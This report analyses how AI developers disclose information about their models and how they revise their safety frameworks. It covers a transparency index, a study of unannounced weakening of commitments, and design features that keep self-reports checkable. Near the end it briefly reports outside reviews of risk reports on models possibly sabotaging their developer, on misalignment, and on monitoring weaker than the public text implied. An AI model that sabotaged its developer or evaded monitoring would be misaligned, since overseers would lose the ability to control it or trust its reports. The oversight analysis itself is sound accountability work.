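Model reports can go out of date quickly. In its compliance framework, OpenAI promises to decide every six months whether to update the report on each of its most capable models. It will not consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU Code, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month. The last exception could matter a lot for a company that releases models often, because people may keep using the old model after its successor is released.

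The longest record of what developers disclose about their models comes from *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) and its two successors. A foundation model is a large model that can be used to build many products. Each edition scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about topics such as training data, computing power, risk tests and usage, with one point for each question a company answers well enough in public.

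| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Source of the information | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers' own search | Original 100 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports that companies submitted | Original 100 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Reports from seven companies, researchers' search for six | New 100 |

The rise in 2024 partly reflected new disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 questions. They did so because researchers sent them a list and asked. For some companies, the new information was only that they used no human labour to create training data, which readers could not have inferred from their silence the year before.

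Wan and colleagues conclude that this progress has since deteriorated, but their figures support a weaker claim because newly included companies account for part of the fall in scores. The 2025 edition included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, and xAI tied with Midjourney for the lowest score, 14.

But companies that had taken part before also lost points. Mistral fell by 37, Meta by 29 and OpenAI by 14, while Google, Anthropic and Amazon fell by between two and six. Researchers had to find the information themselves for six companies, including Mistral and Anthropic. Companies that prepare their own reports tend to score considerably higher, but this can't explain Meta's fall, because Meta was not one of the six.

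The index's new questions are a bigger problem for the comparison, because many are more demanding than those they replaced. For instance, a question about whether a company describes its model's risks was replaced by one about whether it provides a taxonomy of the risks it considered during development. A company could publish the same report in both years and get a lower score in 2025.

This tension dates from the 2023 edition, whose stated aims were to show whether developers became more or less transparent over time and to change the questions as the technology changed.

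A few losses of disclosure don't depend on how companies were scored. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power used to train its model and estimates of the energy consumed and carbon emitted. In 2025 it disclosed none of these, yet its transparency score of 66 was still among the top three. A company can therefore score high even after it stops disclosing specific facts.

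The large American developers Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle group of seven companies, which averaged 36. All five belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one. IBM's score of 95 shows that much fuller disclosure is possible. IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may ask harder questions than the public does, and it may have less to lose from revealing how it builds its models.

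Reports on risk tests can be detailed and still hard to use. Companies now publish many results, but they often don't describe their methods well enough for anyone else to repeat the tests. No company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with its test questions, so readers can't tell whether a model solved a problem or had been trained on the answer.

### Do developers name their training data?

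Training data is among the subjects companies disclose least about. The 2025 index measures whether they disclose the five largest sources of each kind of data, including public datasets, licensed material, users' own data and text generated by other models. This is a useful test of specificity because "publicly available information from the internet" could describe almost any developer's data, while a list of five named sources gives a publisher or an artist somewhere to start looking for their work.

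Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to improve disclosure, and governments have begun to require it. California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training datasets, including the sources or owners. The EU AI Act also requires a summary, on an AI Office template where developers list the internet domains they collected the most content from.

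The Californian wording leaves more room for literal compliance. A developer could argue that "public websites and licensed partners" is a high-level account of its sources, but could hardly present that phrase as a list of domains. Wan and colleagues finished scoring before AB 2013 took effect, so their results can serve as a baseline for the notices companies publish under it. EU signatories already scored slightly higher than other companies in 2025, mainly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies, not because they were more open about their data.

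## When developers revise their safety frameworks, do commitments weaken, and can readers tell?

Two of the most precise rules on testing in developers' frameworks, Anthropic's fourfold trigger for retesting and Naver's three-month schedule, have disappeared since Stelling and colleagues scored them. Naver replaced its rule in July 2026 and announced the change in a press release. Anthropic dropped its rule in February 2026 and published a long post about its new policy. Zhu found in *Silent Revision* (2026) that the post gave a new schedule for reports but did not mention that the fourfold trigger was gone.

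Stelling and colleagues noticed that some commitments weakened between versions, and warned that without change logs outsiders can't easily tell legitimate adaptation from weakening. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, has since measured how much of the change developers disclose.

### How the study worked

Zhu collected every public version of the same 12 companies' frameworks. Of the 43 files, nine are replacements that a company uploaded under an old version label and three are Korean-language texts from Naver, which leaves 31 distinct versions. Five companies had published only one version. The other seven had made 19 revisions, and Zhu traced 12 of them in detail: four by xAI, two each by Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one each by OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Naver.

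Zhu counted as a commitment any statement in which a developer binds itself to a practice, with wording that could range from "must" to "may". For each commitment in the older version, Zhu looked for a counterpart in the newer one, then searched the newer version for commitments that the older one lacked. This produced 710 entries, each with one of six outcomes.

| Outcome | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
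| Retained | No material change | A capability level with a new number and the same wording |
| Strengthened | The commitment binds more tightly | Google went from reviewing its framework "periodically" to updating it at least yearly |
| Weakened | The commitment binds less tightly | Microsoft went from discussing improvements every six months to at least every twelve |
| Removed | No counterpart in the new version | Anthropic's promise to delete a model's weights in some circumstances |
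| Relocated | Survives only in another document or as a recommendation | Anthropic's plans for security audits |
| Added | No predecessor in the old version | Google's new capability levels for less severe risks |

A change is material if it alters at least one of six things: the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who is involved, how strong the obligation is, what the developer will disclose, or what follows from a result. Rewording at the same strength doesn't count. Zhu counted a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one respect and weaker in another.

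### The silent revision rate

Zhu next compared each material change with the developer's account of the revision, such as a changelog, an announcement or a redline (a copy marked to show every edit). A change counts as announced if someone reading only this account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It is partly announced if the account identifies the subject of the change but not the direction, and silent if the account doesn't identify the subject.

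Meta stated clearly in its changelog that its measure for high-risk models had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Microsoft only partly disclosed the change to its twelve-month update interval. From its changelog entry, "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", a reader would learn that the interval had changed but not that it had doubled. When OpenAI revised its voluntary policy in 2025, it dropped a promise to "continue to enable external research and government access" and kept only an optional clause on outside evaluation. None of the 12 items in its changelog mentioned this.

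The silent revision rate has two forms:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

When Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0, it made 86 material changes. It announced 28, partly announced 31 and did not announce 27. The share of unannounced changes is 0.67 (58 ÷ 86) on the strict measure, which includes the partly announced changes, and 0.31 (27 ÷ 86) on the lenient measure, which excludes them. One of the 27 unannounced changes removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

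### How much do developers leave out?

Developers published an account of eight of the 12 revisions. The accounts omitted 252 of the 392 material changes (64%) in those eight revisions on the strict reading and 118 (30%) on the lenient one. In the table, "weaker" includes commitments that a company removed or relocated.

| Revision | Weaker | Stronger | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
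| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
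| xAI, four revisions | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account | No account |

xAI never explained a revision, so it has no rate and doesn't affect the averages. If its 88 material changes counted as silent, the strict rate would rise to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

The strict rate also depends on how finely the researcher divides the text. A changelog usually describes a theme, so a researcher who splits one commitment into three may count one omission three times. Zhu repeated the calculation by section, counting a section as announced if the developer had announced any change in it. The strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

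The coding is the study's weakest part. Zhu, who held the hypothesis and designed the coding rules, also settled the disputed entries. The only other coders were versions of Claude, a model made by Anthropic, one of the companies under study. Claude helped with the first pass, and two versions of it recoded a sample of 50 entries. No human has independently checked the results. On the 33 sampled entries that required judging how fully the developer had announced a change, the two versions' agreement with Zhu had a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.6, below the 0.667 that Krippendorff recommends even for tentative conclusions.

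They disagreed mostly about whether a change was announced or only partly announced, which affected individual entries more than the totals. In that sample, the strict rate was 52% and 55% using the two models' codes, and 58% using Zhu's. The lenient rate is less stable. It fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the entries on which the coding runs disagreed and moved dozens of changes from silent to partly announced. That revision weakened the paper's headline finding, which counts in Zhu's favour, but it also shows how much the 30% depends on one judgment about what identifies a subject.

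The study has no comparison group, so it does not show whether companies explain changes to privacy policies or aviation manuals better than AI developers explain changes to their safety frameworks. Still, under every version of the coding, readers who relied on a developer's account would have missed the direction of at least about half the changes.

### Would a longer account help?

Longer accounts of revisions were not necessarily more complete. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words but, on the strict reading, did not mention 67% of the changes. Google DeepMind's account of its move to version 3.1 was 358 words long and did not mention 48%.

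Zhu suggests that dividing an account into separate items helps more than making it longer, because accounts with more items tended to have lower rates. The rank correlation is −0.58, but with eight revisions it would need to reach about −0.74 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Microsoft and Google DeepMind each listed six items, yet their strict rates were 86% and 48%. Prose accounts did slightly worse than itemised ones (70% against 61%), but the difference could easily be chance.

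A redline shows every edit, so Zhu assigns redlined revisions a silent rate of zero by definition. To test this, Zhu traced Anthropic's redlined revision from version 3.0 to 3.1 and found five material changes, four of which weakened a commitment and one of which added something. The redline marked all five. On its version-history page, Anthropic described two of the edits as minor clarifications and mentioned "smaller edits for style and clarity elsewhere". Without the redline, two of the five changes would have been silent on the strict reading. One of those two went beyond style because it affected which internal models a risk report must cover.

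Anthropic has provided redlines, which mark changes from the previous version, for five of the eight revisions to its safety framework. It did not provide one for version 3.0, which it called "a comprehensive rewrite". Even a redline doesn't show which edits matter. The redline for version 3.1 has 15 blocks of changes, six of them purely editorial. For two of the five material changes, nothing Anthropic published shows whether the commitments became stronger or weaker.

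Companies sometimes change a framework without changing its version number. Most of the nine files replaced this way differed only in details such as spelling or a broken link. But Meta's replacement of version 1.1, which Zhu dates to March 2025, narrowed the framework's scope. The original covered models that match or exceed the most capable existing ones, while the replacement covered only models that exceed them. Meta also changed the trigger for withholding a model. Two people who downloaded "version 1.1" in different months could therefore have copies with different commitments.

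### Do commitments weaken?

Across all 12 revisions, Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments. In 230 of them, or 75%, the developer weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. That share stays between 67% and 78% when any one company is left out, and falls only to 70% when mixed changes are excluded.

More than half of the commitments in the older versions did not weaken. About 43% came through without a material change, and 14% became stronger. The other 43% became weaker, disappeared or moved, about three times as many as became stronger. The three-quarters figure is higher because the 306 exclude commitments that stayed the same.

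The 75% also leaves out 173 new commitments. If each counted as a gain, the additions and strengthenings together would slightly outnumber the 230 losses. But a new commitment doesn't necessarily make up for a loss. The study counts a new "may" the same as a new "must", and a third of the additions come from Meta's 2026 revision alone.

Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision is the best counterexample to a general decline. It has 10 strengthenings, 11 additions and only six weakenings. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, introduced lower capability levels that trigger some protections earlier, and raised the recommended security for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks. A small but important edit also removed the words "for example" from the conditions for accepting a dangerous model's risk. In version 3.0, Google would consider that risk acceptable "if,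 for example," it met certain conditions, which left room for other routes to approval.

### Are developers quieter about weakening?

On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. One would expect this difference if companies preferred to talk about improvements rather than weakenings. Zhu thinks the pattern fits Meyer and Rowan's idea of decoupling, but doesn't infer that anyone meant to hide anything.

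On the lenient reading, the gap almost vanishes, at 33% against 30%. Companies were about as likely to mention the subject of a weakening as the subject of a strengthening, but they more often gave the direction of the change when it was a strengthening. It is easy to write "we have strengthened our security requirements", but companies tend to describe weakened requirements as "updated".

Even the strict result depends heavily on Google DeepMind. Its two revisions gave the direction of none of the 23 weakenings but 11 of the 17 strengthenings. The other developers omitted the direction for 65% of weakenings and 59% of strengthenings, a gap of only six points. Seven of the eight revisions omitted it more often for weakenings, but some of these comparisons involve very few changes. OpenAI's revision had two strengthenings and Anthropic's version 3.0 had four.

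Zhu reports that a gap this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. That test treats changes as independent, but changes in the same revision share an author and an announcement. Zhu warns about this problem when comparing types of account, and it applies here too. The evidence that developers weaken existing commitments more often than they strengthen them is much better than the evidence that they are quieter about weakening them.

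### Weaker is not the same as vaguer

A commitment can become weaker without becoming less clear. "Every twelve months" is as specific as "every six months", and an overseer can check either. Zhu measured whether commitments became less binding, so the 75% is not an estimate of how much text became boilerplate. Zhu does not separately report how many commitments became vaguer, but the study's examples show that weakening and added vagueness often occur in the same revision.

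| Commitment | Before | After | Weaker? | Vaguer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Unclear from this phrase | Yes |
| Who reviews safety decisions at Google | Bodies "such as" three named councils | "the appropriate governance function" | Partly | Yes |
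| Google's safety case after release | "will be updated" | "may be updated if deemed necessary" | Yes | Hardly |
| Microsoft's discussion of improvements | Every six months | At least every twelve months | Yes | No |
| How much dishonesty xAI accepts | A rate below one in two on MASK, a test of whether models lie | Criteria for whether each risk is "acceptable" | Impossible to tell | Yes |

xAI's old threshold was a low bar, since a model could lie in almost half of its answers on the test and still pass. But anyone with the test results could check it. The new wording would suit almost any developer, so here a specific commitment did turn into boilerplate. Nobody can tell whether xAI's actual standard rose or fell.

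The three Google examples come from the revision of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* from version 2.0 (February 2025) to version 3.0 (September 2025). Zhu's rules are a little awkward here. They treat lists that follow "e.g." or "such as" as illustrations, so deleting one shouldn't count as a material change. By that rule, deleting either the "2x" or the three councils would not be material by itself.

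Both passages still changed in ways that matter. For the research threshold, Google also dropped the reference period of 2020 to 2024, which wasn't an example, and "historical rates" could mean almost any period. The old threshold applied to a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate progress, while the new one requires that it "has been used". The commitment is therefore weaker as well as vaguer, because a model that could speed up research but that nobody has yet used in this way would have crossed the old threshold and not the new one.

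In version 2.0 of its framework, Google promised that the AGI Safety Council would periodically review how the framework was working in practice. It didn't guarantee that council, or the others it named, a role in approving response plans, because it joined their names with "and/or". Version 3.0 names no council, so outsiders no longer have a firm answer about who is responsible. The loss is smaller for safety cases, the written arguments that a model's risks are acceptably low, because version 2.0 had already left their approval to an unnamed "appropriate corporate governance body".

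The change to Google's commitment to update safety cases after release is easier to judge. Google used to promise an update and now reserves the right to make one. But it also added a promise to send any material update to its governance function for review, which strengthens the commitment in one respect.

A less noticeable edit to the cyberattack threshold is probably a better example of lost precision than the missing "2x". In version 2.0, a model crossed one threshold if it cut the cost of serious attacks by "an order of magnitude or more" compared with the AI tools of 2024. In version 3.0, it has to provide "sufficient uplift" for additional harm "at severe scale". The tenfold reduction was part of the old definition, not an illustration, so Google had a specific amount to test against. Google replaced it with "sufficient", which leaves the amount to its own judgment.

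In their announcement, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote that Google had "sharpened" its capability definitions to identify the most critical threats. They may have meant that the thresholds now focused on fewer and worse dangers. The definitions for cyberattacks and research acceleration did not become more precise, so a reader who understood "sharpened" in that sense would have been wrong about those two.

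Another threshold became easier to picture and probably easier to test. Version 2.0 had a level for AI that could automate the AI research "pipeline" at a competitive cost. Version 3.0 changed this to AI that could replace any team of Google researchers working on AI capabilities, at about the same total cost. One revision can therefore make some thresholds more specific and others less so, and an average score for the whole document would hide both changes.

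Version 3.1 did not bring back the "2x", the tenfold reduction or the councils. Google added a section on governance and listed it in the changelog as a description of its internal structure. In one of the section's three sentences, Google states that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization", without naming a person or a committee. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis that considers the revision an improvement overall, calls the section "thin". Any large company could publish it unchanged. In a little over a year, Google's description of its governance went from named councils to an unnamed function to boilerplate, but a study that only checked for a governance section would record an improvement.

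Anthropic handled a similar threshold differently. Its version 3.0 described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". The threshold was unclear despite the number, because it could mean either faster progress in AI or merely more productive researchers. After readers pointed this out, Anthropic specified in version 3.1 that it meant faster progress.

### The companies' reasons

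Developers sometimes weaken a commitment because of what they learned while trying to keep it. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days past its three-month deadline, and that the delay had led to better tests. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. This may have been a sensible trade, since frequent testing is of little use if the tests are poor. Readers could judge the change for themselves because Anthropic published the old interval, the new one and the reason.

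The dispute over version 3.0 is harder to settle. Earlier versions required Anthropic to pause training or delay a release if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for giving up such unilateral commitments:

- Tests often can't show whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but these tests don't prove that the risk is high.
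- Governments have put competitiveness ahead of safety, and Anthropic had hoped that they would act as models became more dangerous.
- One company may be unable to provide the safeguards for the most capable models. Anthropic cites a report from RAND, a research organisation, which found that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible".

Anthropic considered defining the higher safety levels so that it could easily meet them, but decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy. That is a good argument for being open about a change. But a company can always pause on its own, however hard the safeguards are to build. Anthropic's reasons justify dropping the promise only if a pause would achieve little while competitors carried on. Anthropic seems to assume this, because it now promises to delay development only if it has a significant lead over its competitors.

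Anthropic also added a public roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as targets rather than hard commitments, and a requirement to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Outside experts must review these reports in some circumstances. An overseer may now learn more about Anthropic's models but have fewer promises to hold the company to.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the research organisation GovAI call version 3.0 the most significant update so far to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Many people who follow the company closely think it broke its word, according to the blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. In the LessWrong forum discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant recalls Anthropic employees insisting more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.

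These critics could object because Anthropic had explained the change. An earlier weakening was easier to miss. Version 1.0 contained a general commitment to pause whenever safety procedures fell behind. In October 2024, version 2.0 replaced this with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", and allowed faster or simpler measures in the meantime. A narrower promise to pause training survived until version 3.0. Zhu found no mention of the replacement in Anthropic's account of the version 2.0 revision.

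Microsoft lengthened its review interval to match its legal obligations. SB 53 and the EU Code both call for a review at least once a year, so Microsoft reduced a stricter voluntary promise to the legal minimum. Google went from no fixed schedule to a review at least once a year. The two commitments converged in content, which made Microsoft's weaker and Google's stronger.

### What the law requires when a framework changes

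Under SB 53, a large developer that makes a material modification to its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't define a material modification. Signatories of the EU Code must send each framework update to the AI Office within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. They don't always have to publish the framework, so the public may never see the changelog.

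Neither duty requires a developer to list each change, so a developer could satisfy both with statements like Microsoft's line about its update cadence. That line gives a reason and identifies a subject, but readers can't tell from it that the company now reviews its framework half as often.

Zhu compared revisions from before and after 1 January 2026, when SB 53 took effect. The strict rate was 60% in the three earlier revisions and 67% in the five later ones, so silence didn't fall. But this is very weak evidence of the law's effect, because the later group includes Meta, Microsoft and Naver, none of which appears in the earlier one. Only two companies appear in both groups. Anthropic's rate rose from 56% to 67%, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. And since the law requires only a reason, a developer could comply fully without lowering its rate.

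The comparison also includes documents that the duty doesn't cover, such as Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, which contributes more than a third of the later changes.

The changelog for the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic maintains for SB 53, lists four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. In the March entry, Anthropic wrote that it had revised the risk tiers in all four categories "to better align with our evolving threat models", but the entry doesn't show whether the tiers became stricter or looser. When Zhu collected the documents, the three earlier versions were no longer on the website that hosts the framework. Anthropic has published marked-up copies of most changes to its voluntary policy, but outsiders can't check the changes to the framework, the one document that California can enforce, unless somebody saved the old versions.

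xAI's latest revision also raises a question about compliance. Between December 2025 and June 2026 the company made 44 material changes to its framework, 24 of which weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, and Zhu found no published explanation. If this is the framework that xAI maintains under SB 53, it should have published a justification by the end of July. It may have done so somewhere Zhu didn't look, or it may rely on another document to comply.

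Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change to a commitment, along with its direction, so that readers can check the list against the text. Zhu adds that a redline would automatically satisfy this requirement, but a redline doesn't show direction, and it would be of limited use after a complete rewrite, when nearly every line is new. Developers would still decide which changes are material, so a company could omit an edit it considered stylistic. The AI Office could catch such omissions more easily than the public, since it receives every update from the Code's signatories and could already calculate their silent revision rates.

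## Which design features keep self-reports useful to overseers?

An itemised list of changes, such as Zhu proposes, would help a reader who is comparing two versions of a framework. It would not help someone trying to understand the Treasury's sentence, or an applicant refused by a system that was never listed in a register. These failures have different causes and need different remedies, some of which conflict. For example, fining companies for breaking promises gives them a reason to promise less.

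The evidence for these remedies is uneven too. Researchers have seen a few of them change AI disclosures, usually at a handful of organisations. They have tested others only on American companies' reports or on the records of online platforms.

### Questions that a platitude can't answer

An agency could satisfy the first Australian Standard's combined item on public impact by restating it in the negative. Form designers can prevent this by asking for one fact at a time, and only for facts that the question doesn't contain. The fictional Boat Licensing Office could answer each question on the left below without looking anything up.

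| Easy to echo | Hard to echo |
|---|---|
| How do you ensure appropriate human review? | Of the refusals that BoatRank recommended last year, what share did an officer read in full? |
| How do you protect the public from harm? | What was the most serious error you found last year? |
| Do you comply with relevant laws? | Which laws did you consider when you designed the system? |

The last question on the right is close to one that Weatherall and colleagues recommended. An agency could copy its list of laws from another agency, but a lawyer would notice a missing statute. A general assurance lists nothing specific, so a lawyer couldn't check it for omissions.

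The evidence from the American inventories is mixed. Agencies chose from OMB's fixed list of AI techniques in nearly every entry, though their answers were often less specific. OMB's open request for reasons worked less well, since the Justice Department answered it by repeating OMB's definition. Australia will soon provide a fairer test. It has split its combined item, so by the end of February 2027 anyone with copies of the old statements can check whether the new answers are plainer.

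Agencies can still get around a precise question by choosing a convenient definition. The Boat Licensing Office could report that it makes no automated decisions if it counts an officer's click on "approve" as the decision. A good question therefore needs a definition and at least one borderline case.

New questions also take time to answer. If each took an agency two hours a year, six new questions for Australia's 94 bound agencies would take 1,128 hours, or about two-thirds of one official's working year. That is a small burden for a national government. But two hours is a reasonable assumption only if the agency already has the figure. An office whose software doesn't record which refusals an officer opened would have to change the software first.

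### Names, numbers and somebody to call

Overseers can check a self-report when its statements are specific enough to be proven false. Naver promised to test its models every three months, so an outsider could have noticed a missed test. Amazon's promise to test "on an ongoing basis" is too vague for anyone to show that the company broke it.

The best evidence that specific disclosures help readers comes from American annual reports. Hope and colleagues found that share prices reacted more strongly to reports with specific risk factors and that analysts could judge those companies' risks better. Investors can gain or lose money based on the details, so the benefit may be smaller for readers of an agency's web page.

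Organisations can choose details that make them look good. For example, "Officers overturned 41 refusals" suggests careful review if the model recommended 60 refusals, but very little review if it recommended 40,000. Disclosure forms should therefore also require the total and the period it covers, and require the same measures the following year.

A job title is usually better than a personal name for identifying the accountable official, because it stays correct when the official leaves and exposes that person to less abuse. The title needs a contact address that reaches someone who knows the system, since a general mailbox may only reach someone who forwards email.

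Detailed disclosures can also help people evade detection. If a tax office publishes the exact pattern that makes its model flag a return, some people will avoid the pattern and keep cheating. But an overseer mostly needs to know how often the model is wrong, whom it is wrong about and what happens to them next. That information doesn't help cheats much, so the need to keep the detection rule secret doesn't justify withholding the error rate.

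### Letters from a regulator

A better form can't help if an agency fills it in badly and nobody objects. Staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) routinely review companies' filings and send a comment letter when something looks inadequate. The company has to reply and often agrees to change its next report, and the SEC later publishes the exchange.

SEC comment letters also affect companies that don't receive one. *The Spillover Effect of SEC Comment Letters on Qualitative Corporate Disclosure* (Brown, Tian and Tucker, 2018) found that companies that had received no letter revised their risk factors more after the SEC had commented on those of the industry leader, a close rival or many of their peers. Bills et al. found that the effects also spread between companies that share an audit office. A regulator that can read only a few reports closely might therefore improve many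 others by publishing its comments.

More rewriting doesn't necessarily mean better disclosure. Research on climate disclosure offers slightly more direct evidence. *SEC Oversight on Climate-Related Disclosures* (Cong, Li and colleagues) studied letters that the SEC sent in 2021 and 2022 and found that companies wrote more about climate risk in their next annual reports. The increase was larger at companies with more exposure to climate change. This is encouraging, because the blanket rule on risk factors had drawn the most filler from companies with little risk to report. But the paper identified climate disclosure by counting two-word phrases, and a company can add many of those without disclosing any new facts.

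Reviewers can also encourage companies to write boilerplate. American companies with more standardised risk factors are less likely to get a letter from reviewers about them, so a cautious lawyer may conclude that standard wording is safest. A regulator could weaken this incentive by choosing some reports for review at random and others because they closely resemble other companies' reports.

Outside questions and reviews have sometimes served as informal comment letters for AI disclosures. In 2024, questions from the Foundation Model Transparency Index's researchers prompted companies to disclose new information. Anthropic has also revised reports during outside review. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developer, received a revised version on 3 March, and expected the public text to change to match. But a review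 doesn't always produce an adequate text. METR also expected Anthropic to revise a report on the risk of AI automating research, and updated its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* to anticipate those changes. The updated review still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

Reviewing self-reports mainly takes the reader's time, and some schemes need little of it. Australia's 94 mandatory statements average 554 words each, or about 52,000 words in total. One official could read them all in a few days and write to the ten agencies with the worst statements. The Digital Transformation Agency currently collects the statements without checking them. Weatherall and colleagues suggested that it at least add a note to any statement it considers not fully compliant.

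### A heading for the generic part

In 2020 the SEC also adopted a rule aimed at generic risk factors. Companies must now put any risk that could apply to almost every business at the end of the section, under the heading "General Risk Factors", unless they explain how it affects them specifically. A company whose risk section is longer than 15 pages must also add a summary of no more than two pages.

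The rule allows boilerplate but puts it under a heading where readers can stop. A company can avoid the heading by adding its own name to a general risk, as in "A recession could reduce demand for Acme's products". Deloitte and the University of Southern California examined large companies' first reports under the rule and titled their findings *Many companies struggle to adopt spirit of amended SEC risk disclosure rules* (2021).

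The idea would suit AI transparency statements. An agency could put everything that is true of all agencies, such as the policies that bind them, below a line at the end of its statement. Readers could then see how little information some statements contain about the agency itself.

### Fixed fields

Requiring structured data constrains disclosures more than asking a good question does, because it limits what counts as an answer. The largest trial so far is in content moderation, not AI registers. Since September 2023, the EU's Digital Services Act has required large online platforms to send the European Commission a standard record of each decision to remove or restrict a user's content. The record has fields for the type of restriction, the legal or contractual reason, and whether software found the content or made the decision.

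*The Digital Services Act's Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci) analysed all 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms submitted to the database in its first 100 days, and compared them with the platforms' own transparency reports. A considerable share of the data was inconsistent, partly because the form's categories didn't always fit what platforms needed to report. X had the most problems. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal and colleagues, 2024) examined 131 million records from November 2023 and similarly found that the database's structure left platforms a lot of discretion over what to disclose.

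A fixed field ensures an answer in the right format, but two organisations may mean different things by the same answer. The American inventories have the same problem on a smaller scale: one office's entry lists PATTERN as high-impact and another's does not. But researchers could find the platforms' contradictions only because the data had a common format, and nobody could have made the same comparison across 353 million paragraphs of prose.

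Written definitions and automatic cross-checks would catch some inconsistencies before publication. They cannot catch a false answer that is consistent with all the others.

Fixed forms also become outdated. A form from 2022 would probably have had no field for an AI agent that sends emails or changes files on its own, so an agency could answer every question and still leave out the main risk. But if the government rewrites the form every year, readers can't compare answers over time, as happened with the questions OMB dropped after 2024. A reasonable compromise is to keep a small core of questions unchanged for several years, revise the rest on a published schedule, and end with an open question about anything important that the form missed. Most agencies will answer "nothing to add" to the open question, but that answer will be hard to defend if something they already knew about later goes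 wrong.

### Reviewers who can read the unpublished part

All the remedies so far improve the text an organisation publishes, but they can't show whether it gives a fair picture. To judge that, someone has to see what the organisation left out.

Anthropic's risk reports offer a rare chance to compare the public and internal versions of a self-report. The second report, published in August 2026, covers February to July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the claim that misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer didn't intend, were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. They read the internal version, which contained examples that the public one left out. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, mainly because its models weren't capable enough to do such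 harm. But the withheld examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

This fairly light review relied on the internal report alone, but that one extra document changed the reviewers' view of an important safeguard. No measure of wording could have detected the problem, because the public passages might have been specific about everything they included.

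METR, which employs the three reviewers, also assessed in much more depth how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, holding about fifteen interviews and studying internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

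The public and private versions of Anthropic's August report also differed on how much AI had sped up its work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two passages. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that the speedup was considerable, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and wrote that exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible, though it considered the estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

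The public wording was defensible and included a number, but it left out the uncertainty, which mattered because the result was so close to 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

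Outside review can give the public a conclusion with little of the evidence behind it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose that the redactions mattered, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

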